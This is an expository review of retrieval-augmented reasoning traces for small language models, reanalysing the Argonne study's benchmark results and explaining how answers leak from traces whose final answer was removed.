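# Giving small language models a stronger model's reasoning traces as retrieved context: whether it helps, and how to test it without leaking answers

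## Small models, reasoning traces and retrieval

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so new information can reach the model only through the prompt, which is the text it continues. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the prompt and reply can contain together.

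Reasoning-trace retrieval adds a stronger model's reasoning to a weaker model's prompt to help it answer questions. The stronger model, called the writer model, works through a large set of questions, and a database stores the text of its reasoning on each one, called a reasoning trace. When the weaker model, called the reader model, is given a question, a search program finds the stored traces closest to that question and adds them to the prompt. Reader models often score much higher with these traces, but it is less clear why.

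### What counts as small, and who wants it

No agreed line separates small models from large ones. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) lists published upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper hosted by NVIDIA's research arm, instead defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and replies fast enough for one user. In 2025, most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition. From here on, "small" means 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, the range of the reader models that Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025) tested in their work on trace retrieval, *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*. For comparison, the large model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters.

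Small models take fewer resources to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Small models also help organisations keep data confidential. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) is intended for organisations such as government departments, whose data may not leave the premises and whose hardware cannot run the largest open models. Many jobs are also too narrow to need a general-purpose model. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) tested nine models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 1,085 multiple-choice questions, gave some of them extra training that required little computation, and concluded that a few were already usable as local specialists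 for structured, repetitive work.

Small models store less knowledge than larger ones and are often less reliable on problems with many steps. A model with one billion parameters may lack the facts needed to answer a question in radiation biology. The usual remedy is to look up those facts and give them to the model.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They distinguished the knowledge in a model's parameters from knowledge in an external index, which people can inspect, correct and replace without retraining.

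The preparation happens once. Software cuts the source documents into short passages called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. A separate neural network then converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the coordinates of a point. This network is trained to place texts with related meanings near each other. An index stores the embeddings and can quickly find the neighbours of any point.

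When a question comes in, an embedding network converts it in the same way and the index returns the nearest chunks. Nearness is often cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a chunk embedding d it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program takes the k highest-scoring chunks, where k is commonly between three and ten, and puts them into the prompt with the question. The model then generates its reply as it would for any other prompt.

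The index returns texts that resemble the question, whether or not they help to answer it. A correct answer also does not have to come from the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues' system was right in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. The model's parameters must have supplied at least part of those correct answers.

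A small context window also limits how much retrieved text a model can use. Two of the reader models that Gokdemir and colleagues tested have windows of 2,048 tokens. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used three chunks of 512 tokens with much larger models. In a 2,048-token window, those chunks would take up 1,536 tokens and leave about 500 for the question, the answer options and the reply, so long traces must be shortened before models this limited can use them.

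### From chain of thought to reasoning traces

Until 2022, the standard way to show a language model a task was to prompt it with a few solved examples, each a question and a bare answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the intermediate steps. In one of their examples, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The solution states that the two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is eleven, then gives the answer. With eight such examples in the prompt, large models wrote out steps for new problems and solved many more of them than with bare answers.

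Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra length alone explained the improvement. They had models print a row of dots in place of the steps, and scores stayed about the same as without chain of thought. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better. So both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and often did worse than without them.

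That limit no longer holds, because developers now train models to write out steps unprompted. The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its first version learned by reinforcement learning, without examples of good reasoning. The model attempted problems, and an automatic check rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout with the reasoning between two markers. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its working grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem. Such models are called reasoning models, and small ones exist too. Even a general-purpose model can do well without prompting for steps: *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, solves 88.6% of the school-level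 word problems in the benchmark GSM8K when it sees only the problem.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes a finished reply as a pair (r, a), where r is the reasoning trace and a is the answer that a program extracts from the reply. Deleting the answer often hides little because the trace leads so plainly to it, and this is the root cause of answer leakage. The term "reasoning trace" covers both the native output of reasoning models and the working that an ordinary model writes when a prompt asks for it.

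### Three routes from a strong model to a weak one

The best-established way to pass reasoning on is to train the weaker model on the stronger one's traces, which is called distillation. In the pipeline that *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes as standard, a "teacher" produces prompts, traces and answers, and training adjusts the parameters of a smaller "student" to reproduce them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to make small versions of R1. The traces contribute something beyond the answers. In one experiment in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student completed 41.5% of a set of website tasks after training on full traces, and 33.6% after training on the same data with the reasoning removed. But distillation needs hardware and time, and changing what the student learned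 means training it again.

Worked examples in the prompt, in the manner of Wei and colleagues, are the same for every question and leave the model's parameters unchanged. They have largely stopped helping current models, at least in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters examples written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, and found little or no gain over a plain instruction to reason step by step. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" did not hurt performance much in most cases, which suggests that the models made little use of the content. Weaker models such as Llama-3.2-1B, and older ones such as Llama-2-7B, still benefited. Pushkin and colleagues found that examples lowered the score of Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. It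 got at most 74.2% on GSM8K with examples from the benchmark's training set, and 83.8% with none.

Trace retrieval also works through the prompt, but the prompt changes with each question. A collection may hold tens of thousands of traces, and the index returns the few nearest to the question. The owner can add to the collection or replace it quickly. However, every query needs a longer prompt.

Choosing examples to suit the question may not be enough to explain why retrieved traces help where fixed examples do not. Cheng and colleagues also selected ordinary worked solutions from the training set by similarity and by several other rules, and for the stronger models the results were mostly no better than with no examples. Large gains from retrieved traces therefore should not be assumed, and any that appear need an explanation. The test covered only mathematics and short, conventional solutions,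 so it does not rule out gains from longer traces or in subjects that depend on facts.

### Scoring multiple-choice answers

Most of the relevant experiments use multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark them. There are two common ways to do it. The model can write a reply, from which a program extracts a letter. Or the program can skip the reply and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. For an option a made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, following a prompt x, the score is the log-likelihood

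ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁),

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Every further token lowers the sum, so long options are at a disadvantage unless the scorer corrects for length, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out. Comparing only the letters A, B, C and D avoids this.

These details can change scores by more than the effect under study. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same set of replies scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three extraction rules. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one worked example. It scored 3.0% on GSM8K when a program searched for the benchmark's own answer format, and 86.9% when they prompted the model to return just the final number. The reasoning was presumably much the same in both cases. A typical marking scheme, such as the one in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance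 Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), counts any reply without a recognisable answer as wrong.

This is a hazard for trace retrieval because text added to a prompt changes the form of the reply as well as its content. If a small model rambles without traces but clearly names an option with them, its score will rise even though it solves no additional problems. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the worked examples in their experiments served mainly to align the format of the replies.

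A model that guesses at random among k options is right 1/k of the time. This chance level is 25% for four options and 14.3% for the seven options that Gokdemir and colleagues used. If a model can answer a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/k. A score below chance usually points to unreadable replies or a mismatch in the scoring.

### Percentage points and relative gains

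One result from the study by Gokdemir and colleagues, which they carried out at Argonne National Laboratory, shows how much depends on the way a gain is expressed. TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, answered 17.6% of the questions correctly without help and 43.4% with retrieval. The difference is 43.4 − 17.6 = 25.8 percentage points. The relative gain divides that difference by the starting score: 25.8 / 17.6 = 1.47, or 147%. (The retrieved texts in this comparison were passages from scientific papers. With traces the same model reached between 58% and 71%.)

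Both figures are correct, but the second is high in large part because the starting score was only about three points above chance. By the formula above, TinyLlama could answer about 4% of the questions without guessing at first and about 34% afterwards. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that retrieved traces raised the score of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a far stronger model, from 53.3% to 80.0% on competition mathematics. That gain of 26.7 points is slightly larger than TinyLlama's, but the relative gain they report is 50.1%. Relative gains almost automatically make the help look very large for the weakest models, so percentage points are a safer unit for comparing models.

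### Whose question the trace was written for

The two studies took their traces from different questions, and this difference matters more than any choice of unit. In the Argonne study, the writer model, GPT-4.1, answered the test questions themselves but was told to leave out the final answer. The reader models retrieved from these own-question traces. Arabzadeh and colleagues built their collection from a separate set of problems and removed entries that closely resembled a test question, so their reader models saw other-question traces.

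Own-question traces give the small model a stronger model's reasoning on the test question itself, with the final answer removed, while other-question traces give it reasoning on different questions. A high score therefore means something different in each case. Own-question traces can help only if a stronger model has already worked on the question, so they are of little use for new questions, and the removed answer may be easy to guess from the rest of the trace. Other-question traces are closer to what a hospital or laboratory could deploy. Their particular risk is corpus overlap, since the collection may contain the test question or a close variant of it.

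If a leaked answer, overlap, or a tidier reply format does not explain a gain, the trace may have stated facts that the reader model lacked, shown it a method, or merely prompted it to use an ability it already had (elicitation). An accuracy score alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. Whether retrieved traces help small models should therefore be tested separately for each of the two kinds of trace, using experiments whose results could differ depending on the cause.

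## Traces written for the test questions: the Argonne study

The Argonne study is the main experiment on traces written for the test questions. Gokdemir and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at a workshop of SC25, a supercomputing conference. The first author's doctoral dissertation, *Toward a Computable Scientific Corpus* (Gökdemir, 2026), reports the same scores and describes the method in more detail.

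Both works emphasize that TinyLlama's score rose from 17.6% to 71.0% with traces on questions about radiation and cancer biology, and the tables confirm these figures. They also report that several small models surpassed GPT-4 on a professional exam, but this compares the small models' scores on one set of questions with GPT-4's score on another.

### From papers to test questions

Gokdemir and colleagues used keywords to download 14,115 full papers and 8,433 abstracts from Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic literature. Their software converted the papers to text and split the text into chunks where the topic shifted. To find these shifts, it embedded overlapping groups of sentences with PubMedBERT, a network trained on biomedical text, and started a new chunk wherever the similarity between neighbouring groups was unusually low. This produced 173,318 chunks.

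GPT-4.1 then summarised each chunk, expanded on its central idea, and wrote one question with one correct answer and six plausible wrong ones. The question had to be about something the chunk mentioned directly, but it could not refer to "the passage", so that a model could answer it without seeing the source. GPT-4.1 then rated every question from 1 to 10 for clarity, correctness, plausibility of the wrong options and educational value. The researchers dropped questions that scored below 7, which left 16,680, or 9.6% of the total.

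For each of the 16,680 questions, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer and three traces in a single call. The detailed trace discusses every option in turn. The focused trace names the key principle and eliminates the wrong options. The efficient trace is a compact rationale. Each format went into its own search index, so the reader models took the test once with each trace format.

GPT-4.1 therefore wrote the questions, set the answer key, checked the key and wrote the traces. Where the key is wrong, GPT-4.1's trace may well contain the same mistake, and a reader model that follows the trace gets credit for a wrong answer. Gokdemir and colleagues do not report a check of the key by human experts. They also do not report GPT-4.1's own score on the questions, which would show roughly how high a reader model could score by following the traces.

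Chunk retrieval is a stronger baseline than it may look, because the chunk index includes the chunk each question came from, so both indexes hold one text closely tied to each test question. But the right trace is probably easier to find. The trace index has 16,680 entries per format, all written for test questions. The chunk index has 173,318, and more than 90% of those belong to questions that the filter removed. A trace also discusses the question and its options, so its wording is likely to be closer to the question's. Some of the advantage of traces could therefore come from easier search, but neither work reports how often the search found the right chunk or the right trace. Reader models received the five nearest chunks; the number of traces they received is not given.

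### What a trace record contains

Gokdemir and colleagues published the layout of their trace records. Each record has general fields, a reasoning block whose fields depend on the format, and an optional grading result.

| Part of the record | Fields |
|---|---|
| General | Question, sometimes with its options; source chunk (optional); list of options; number of the correct option; text of the correct option |
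| Detailed reasoning | A long passage on each option; prediction; scientific conclusion; original model output (optional); notes on how the software extracted the text (optional) |
| Focused reasoning | Key principle; list of dismissed options, with reasons; list of options still viable, with detailed reasoning; prediction; scientific conclusion |
| Efficient reasoning | Quick analysis; elimination; prediction |
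| Grading result (optional) | Whether the prediction was correct; confidence; reasoning; number of the option predicted; number of the correct option |

The prediction is itself a group of fields: the predicted answer, the reasons for it, a confidence level and an explanation of that confidence.

A reader model given a whole record would receive the answer several times. Gokdemir and colleagues clearly meant to prevent this, but they say only that they prompted GPT-4.1 while "explicitly excluding the final answer to prevent leakage", and they do not name the fields they held back. Gökdemir adds that they instructed GPT-4.1 to omit the answer because a trace containing it would turn the task from answering a question into extracting an answer.

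An instruction to a model is less reliable than a deletion, because the model may not follow it. The instruction also seems inconsistent with the record, which has fields for the predicted answer and its grade. Perhaps the software stored the prediction separately and passed on only the reasoning. Even then, the answer could leak if "reasoning" included the reasons for the prediction, the scientific conclusion or the list of dismissed options, because any of these could identify the answer without stating it.

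The README for the released code, ramanathanlab's *distllm*, does not resolve this. *distllm* is a general toolkit for running language models on large computers, and the README lists generating and evaluating multiple-choice questions among its features. The instructions cover embedding, text generation and a chat program, but not the trace records or the prompt that the reader models received. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the evaluation scripts or, better, saved prompts. Until then, "answer-stripped" describes what the researchers intended for these traces, and we don't know how far they succeeded.

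### Results on the generated questions

The table gives the percentage of the 16,680 generated questions that each reader model answered correctly. Chance level is 14.3%.

| Reader model | Parameters (billions) | Context window (tokens) | No help | Chunks | Detailed traces | Focused traces | Efficient traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 2,048 | 17.6 | 43.4 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 58.1 |
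| SmolLM3 | 3 | 32,768 | 47.1 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 128,000 | 74.5 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| OLMo | 7 | 2,048 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 70.9 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Mistral | 7 | 4,096 | 73.7 | 83.9 | 88.6 | 88.9 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3 | 8 | 8,192 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 32,768 | 81.9 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 14 | 32,768 | 77.6 | 85.3 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.4 |

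Every model did better with chunks than alone, and better still with each of the three trace formats. The best trace format beat chunks by 27.6 percentage points for TinyLlama and 29.3 for OLMo, but by only 1.6 to 6.1 points for the other six models. Chunks alone gave those six most of the improvement they got with traces. Llama-3 comes closest to an exception, gaining 3.4 points from chunks and another 3.3 from traces.

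The study's full table does not support the "inverse scaling effect" Gökdemir describes, in which smaller models gain more from traces compared with chunks. He cites TinyLlama, which gained about 28 points, and Qwen-1.5, which gained about 6. But OLMo and Mistral both have 7 billion parameters, and OLMo gained 29.3 points while Mistral gained 5.0. Among the six models with modest gains, the largest, Qwen-1.5, gained the most. TinyLlama and OLMo, which both gained far more, share a context window of 2,048 tokens, the shortest in the study.

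Five chunks may not fit into that window. Neither work gives the length of the chunks, but if each abstract became a single chunk, the full papers produced about 164,900 chunks, or 11.7 per paper. For a paper of 5,000 words, that means about 430 words or 570 tokens per chunk, and about 2,850 tokens for five, so the chunks alone would overflow the window. This could explain why the two models did badly with chunks, in which case the large advantage of traces comes mostly from traces being shorter. Running both models again with one or two chunks would test this with little compute.

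Gökdemir offers three other hypotheses for why traces might beat chunks: they contain less irrelevant material, they lay out the path from evidence to answer, and they draw on all of GPT-4.1's knowledge rather than on one paper. All three are plausible, but scores would also rise if the small model could identify the removed answer from the trace.

His only numerical support is weak. The traces take up about 50 megabytes and the chunk embeddings 747, which he calls a compression ratio of roughly 15 that reflects how focused the traces are. But most of that difference arises because there are more than ten times as many chunks as test questions. Each trace takes up about 3.0 kilobytes and each chunk about 4.3, a ratio of 1.4. An embedding also takes the same space however long or unfocused its source text is.

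Format made little difference for seven of the eight models, whose best and worst formats were within about 3 points of each other. The efficient format was best for four models, although its traces are about a tenth as long as the detailed ones, and Gökdemir concludes from this that small models benefit from concise guidance. But TinyLlama, the smallest model, did best with the longest traces and scored 12.9 points lower with the shortest. It may need the fuller explanation, or a passage on each option may make the right one easier to spot.

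### The ASTRO exam

The second test draws on the 337 questions that experts, not GPT-4.1, wrote for the 2023 edition of the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) study guide in radiation and cancer biology. Gokdemir and colleagues left out two questions that depend on images. They also had GPT-5 pick out the questions that need no mathematical reasoning or arithmetic, on the grounds that small models cannot be expected to calculate well. GPT-5 picked 189 of the remaining 335, so it classed 44% of them as mathematical. Neither work mentions checking this classification by hand.

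| Reader model | All 335: no help | All 335: chunks | All 335: best traces | Non-mathematical 189: no help | Non-mathematical 189: chunks | Non-mathematical 189: best traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 8.9 | 26.3 | 31.9 | 13.8 | 25.9 | 31.2 |
| SmolLM3 | 37.7 | 70.6 | 77.2 | 46.6 | 75.1 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 80.4 |
| OLMo | 44.6 | 26.9 | 56.3 | 47.1 | 23.8 | 58.7 |
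| Mistral | 49.4 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 54.2 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 82.5 |

The strongest exam result for traces was on the non-mathematical questions, where every model scored higher with traces than with either alternative. Gemma 3, Mistral, Qwen-1.5 and SmolLM3 each scored 14 to 17 points higher with traces than with chunks.

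The claims about the full exam are harder to reconcile with the reported scores. In their introduction, Gokdemir and colleagues write that traces achieved the best accuracy for all models, and later that models with traces consistently outperformed unaided ones. But Llama-3 fell from 66.5% without help to 54.2% with traces, and Llama-3.1 did better with chunks than with traces. The text also gives SmolLM3's relative gain over its unaided score as 20%, while the table implies 105%, so it is safer to rely on the tables.

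The comparison with GPT-4 has a bigger problem. Gökdemir puts GPT-4's score at 271 of 335, or 80.9%, and sets it against the small models' scores on the 189 non-mathematical questions. Three of them are above it there: SmolLM3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-1.5. On the same 335 questions that GPT-4 answered, the best small model is SmolLM3 with 77.2%, and none of the eight surpasses GPT-4. GPT-4's score on the non-mathematical questions alone is not reported. With 64 wrong answers in total, it could be anything from 66% to 100%. (The reference for the 271 is a conference abstract by Beattie and colleagues whose title concerns patient consent forms, so the figure itself deserves a check.)

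For the exam, both works report only the best of the three trace formats for each model, but there was only one score each for the unaided model and for chunks. Picking the highest of three scores favours traces even if all three formats are equally good. On 189 questions, luck alone might add two or three points at most, and probably less, since all three formats were tested on the same questions. That is too little to explain the larger gains, but it is comparable to some of the small ones, such as Qwen-1.5's 1.5 points over chunks on the full exam. Reporting only the best format also makes Llama-3's fall more serious, because if 54.2% was its best result with traces, every format lowered its score by at least 12.3 points.

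### What happened on the mathematical questions

The study gives no scores for the 146 mathematical questions, but they follow from the other two sets. If a model's accuracy is A on all 335 questions and B on the 189 non-mathematical ones, its accuracy on the rest is

M = (335A − 189B) / 146.

For Llama-3 without help, this gives (335 × 0.665 − 189 × 0.757) / 146 = 0.55. With traces it gives (335 × 0.542 − 189 × 0.804) / 146 = 0.20. The same calculation for all eight models, in per cent:

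| Reader model | No help | Chunks | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 3 | 27 | 33 |
| SmolLM3 | 26 | 65 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 | 41 | 44 | 35 |
| OLMo | 41 | 31 | 53 |
| Mistral | 36 | 45 | 34 |
| Llama-3 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1 | 49 | 60 | 46 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 42 | 48 | 31 |

The figures for traces are harder to interpret, because the format that did best on the full exam may not be the one that did best on the non-mathematical questions. If they differ, the implied accuracy on the mathematical questions is a lower bound for the format that did best on the full exam, because that format got fewer non-mathematical questions right than the formula assumes, and so more mathematical ones. It is an upper bound for the format that did best on the non-mathematical questions. Llama-3 therefore got at most about 20% of the mathematical questions right with the format that took it to 80.4% on the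 non-mathematical ones.

Gökdemir writes that traces provide less benefit on mathematical questions, but for five of the eight models they lowered the score. Each of those five did worse on the mathematical questions with the trace format that gave its best non-mathematical score than with no help at all. Mistral and Llama-3.1 lost only about three or four questions, but Gemma 3, Qwen-1.5 and Llama-3 lost roughly 6, 11 and 34 points. Chunks, by contrast, helped every model except OLMo. A general weakness at arithmetic cannot explain the losses from traces, since the models were equally weak at it without them.

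Someone who sets up trace retrieval for a subject will not know in advance which questions need a calculation, so the scores on all 335 questions matter most to them. On the full set, traces beat chunks by 1.5 to 6.6 points for five models and by far more for OLMo, but did worse than chunks for the two Llama models.

### Scores that may not measure knowledge

TinyLlama's unaided score of 8.9% on the exam is too low to measure what it knows. The number of options per question is not reported, but random guessing would score 25% with four options and would score as low as TinyLlama only with about eleven. On the mathematical questions, TinyLlama got about 4 of 146 right.

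TinyLlama probably scored this low because many of its replies did not name an option. The grader was a language model, so it could recognise an answer in an untidy reply, but it would have found none if TinyLlama went off topic or repeated the question. If the questions usually had four options and TinyLlama guessed at random whenever it named one, a score of 8.9% would mean that only about 36% of its replies named an option.

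TinyLlama's 23-point gain on the exam with traces, from 8.9% to 31.9%, is much less impressive than it looks, because the first 16 points would only bring it up to the level of guessing among four options. Gokdemir and colleagues describe TinyLlama and OLMo as moving from near-random to competitive accuracy on the non-mathematical questions, but this doesn't fit either model's scores. TinyLlama ended at 31.2%, which is hardly competitive, and OLMo was already well above chance when it started at 47.1%.

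A milder form of the same problem could affect SmolLM3, the model with the most striking results. It gained about 33 points from chunks alone on both tests, while Gemma 3, released in the same year and only slightly larger, gained 9 points on one and 7 on the other. SmolLM3 may know little about radiation biology and be very good at using a text, or its unaided replies may often have been unreadable. Neither work gives the share of replies without a recognisable answer for each model and condition, which would help decide between these explanations.

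OLMo's exam score fell from 44.6% without help to 26.9% with chunks, which again suggests that the prompt overflowed the context window. That is a more likely explanation than the radiation biology passages themselves making the model worse. If the software cut off the end of the prompt, it may have removed the question.

The scores of the two models with short windows support this. Without help, OLMo was far ahead of TinyLlama on both tests. With chunks, they scored almost the same, with 44.3% and 43.4% on the generated questions and 26.9% and 26.3% on the exam. Two such different models are unlikely to have become equally good at reading scientific passages, but a shared limit on how much of the prompt reached them would produce that pattern. Scores would still be higher on the generated questions than on the exam, because the nearest chunk is often the passage on which GPT-4.1 based the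 question.

Format problems may also partly explain Llama-3's 20% on the mathematical questions, since Llama-3.1 has the same number of parameters and still scored 46%. But Llama-3's context window is four times as long as OLMo's, which makes overflow less likely, and a trace about a different calculation could also have led it to a wrong option. Determining how much format contributed would require reading the replies.

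### Where the exam traces came from

How much the exam results mean depends on which traces the reader models could retrieve, and neither work states this. The models may have searched the traces for the 16,680 generated questions, or GPT-4.1 may have answered the exam questions too, so that each had its own trace.

The description of the method suggests that the traces were written for the generated questions, not the exam questions. Gokdemir and colleagues describe writing traces only for the 16,680 generated questions, and Gökdemir likewise writes that GPT-4.1 produced traces for each question "in our benchmark". He calls the exam independent of the pipeline and presents it as a test of whether traces adapt a small model to a field, which would make little sense if the exam questions had traces of their own.

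Two details, however, hint that GPT-4.1 may also have written traces for the exam questions. In the introduction to the 2025 paper, the researchers describe the trace condition as retrieval from traces that GPT-4.1 wrote "while answering the same questions", and then say that they repeated the comparison on the exam. The source chunk is also an optional field in the trace record, which it would have to be if the records covered exam questions, since those have no source chunk.

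The traces used on the exam seem more likely to have been written for the generated questions than for the exam questions, mainly because neither work describes any other source. The scores are inconclusive. The losses on mathematical questions fit this explanation well, since a trace about another problem contains the wrong numbers, whereas GPT-4.1's working on the exam question itself should usually help. The gains on non-mathematical questions fit less well. Traces eliminated 57% of Gemma 3's errors and 80% of SmolLM3's on those questions, compared with 52% and 73% on the generated questions, where every question had its own trace. Traces written for other questions would have to be remarkably well matched to do as much. For the other six models, traces eliminated a smaller share of errors on the exam than on the generated questions, as one would expect if the traces were less closely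 matched.

If that is right, the exam tests traces written for other questions and is the more valuable half of the study. A 3-billion-parameter model would have reached 89.4% on expert-written questions with help from reasoning about different questions. Removing the answers from the traces would matter less, since those answers belong to other questions. Corpus overlap would matter more, because the 16,680 generated questions cover the same field as the exam, and some may ask for the same fact in other words. Neither work reports a search for such pairs.

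If GPT-4.1 also answered the exam questions, the exam repeats the first test's design with new questions. The scores would show how much of GPT-4.1's performance on a question passes to a small model that reads its reasoning on that question. The natural comparison would then be GPT-4.1's own exam score, which is missing. It would also be misleading to say that the small model surpassed GPT-4, because a newer and stronger model would already have worked through every question for the small model.

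A short statement from the researchers, or the list of retrieved traces for a handful of exam questions, would settle the matter.

### Follow-up work

The dissertation is the group's most detailed account so far, but it contains no new experiment on trace retrieval. It uses the same eight reader models, none newer than 2025. Gökdemir lists the reliance on a single writer model as a limitation, because it is unknown whether traces from other models would help as much, but does not list answer leakage.

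It is therefore unclear how small models released in 2026 would do in this test. The 2025 results suggest that the better a model already is, the less it gains on the generated questions. The two Llama models, which scored above 80% without help, gained only 3.3 and 1.6 points when given traces instead of chunks. On the non-mathematical exam questions they gained 7.4 points each, so newer models might still benefit where the collection does not contain the passage a question is based on.

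Gökdemir sees traces mainly as an alternative to distillation, and says one advantage is that people can read and check any trace that contributed to an answer. In a much larger project called ExaForge, the group now aims to use Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne, to generate 100 million traces from 10 million papers. It wants to find out whether a collection that spans many sciences can give small models general scientific reasoning. The results on the generated questions cannot show how well such a collection would work for new questions, because every test question had its own trace.

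## How a trace gives away an answer that has been removed

Answer leakage is information in the context that lets a reader model pick the correct answer without solving the question. It is mainly a problem for own-question traces. In the Argonne study, GPT-4.1 was instructed to leave out its final answer, but a reader model may still be able to work it out from the rest of the trace.

Definitions of leakage differ in how much they count. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies traces passed from one model to another, counts leakage from the first part of a trace that explicitly states the correct answer. For a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, a program searches the trace for the number. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, a judge model looks for a complete statement of the answer and is told not to solve the task or infer anything unstated. A broader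 definition, which also counts answers a reader could infer, is more useful here because stripping a trace removes only explicit statements.

### One question, stripped in stages

An invented example shows the main routes by which an answer can leak. Like the questions in the Argonne study, it has seven options:

> A patient's thyroid contains iodine-131 with an activity of 800 megabecquerels (MBq). The half-life is 8 days. What is the activity after 24 days, if no iodine leaves the body?
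>
> A. 50 MBq  B. 100 MBq  C. 133 MBq  D. 200 MBq  E. 267 MBq  F. 400 MBq  G. 776 MBq

The writer model ended its trace with "The answer is B", and software has deleted that line. Seven parts remain:

> 1. Activity halves every half-life.
> 2. The thyroid starts at 800 MBq, and 24 days is three half-lives.
> 3. 800 / 2 = 400, 400 / 2 = 200, and 200 / 2 = 100.
> 4. An eighth of the original activity remains.
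> 5. C, D, E, F and G are wrong. E, for example, comes from dividing by three instead of halving three times.
> 6. 50 MBq seems low. 100 MBq is a sensible figure for the fourth week after treatment, when most of the dose has decayed.
> 7. Confidence is high because the working ends in a round hundred.

Part 3 is a final calculation whose result matches one option. Part 4 restates the answer in other words, and part 5 rejects other options. Part 6 gives the favoured option more text and more positive wording, and part 7 is a remark about confidence. The table shows what a guesser could infer from the trace and the options, without seeing the question, as more of the trace is removed. This assumes that the guesser can do simple arithmetic and picks at random among options it cannot tell apart.

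| Parts left | What the guesser can infer | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | The last calculation ends at 100 | 100% |
| 1, 2, 4 to 7 | An eighth of 800 is 100 | 100% |
| 1, 2, 5 to 7 | Halving 800 three times gives 100 | 100% |
| 1, 5 to 7 | The result is a round hundred, and 200 and 400 are wrong | 100% |
| 1, 5, 6 | 267 is a third of the starting value, which should have been halved three times | 100% |
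| 1, 6 and the bare list of wrong options | A or B, with warmer wording for B | Above 50% |
| 1 and the bare list of wrong options | A or B | 50% |
| 1 | Probably 50, 100, 200 or 400, each of which is half of the next | 25% |
| None | Nothing | 14.3% |

Several parts of the trace are each enough to identify the answer, so removing only the most obvious one doesn't hide it. Even the reason for rejecting option E reveals that the answer is B. The guesser's chance of being right drops to 50% only when the trace contains nothing about this patient. By then the trace is just a general law and a list of letters, with no reasoning about the question.

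Leakage through rejected options is the easiest kind to measure. If a trace rejects r of n options, a random guess among the rest is correct with probability 1/(n − r). With seven options, rejecting five raises the chance of a correct guess from 14.3% to 50%, and rejecting six leaves only the answer. This leakage is a particular concern with the detailed and focused traces of Gokdemir and colleagues.

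Leaks through wording are the hardest to prevent, because there is no single sentence to delete. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and had them write stories. Guessers then chose between two candidate words. For four of the models, they chose correctly in 70.5% to 79.3% of 420 trials, against 50% by chance. One model whose secret was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A writer model may similarly give away the option it favours, though a scientific explanation leaves less room for this than a story.

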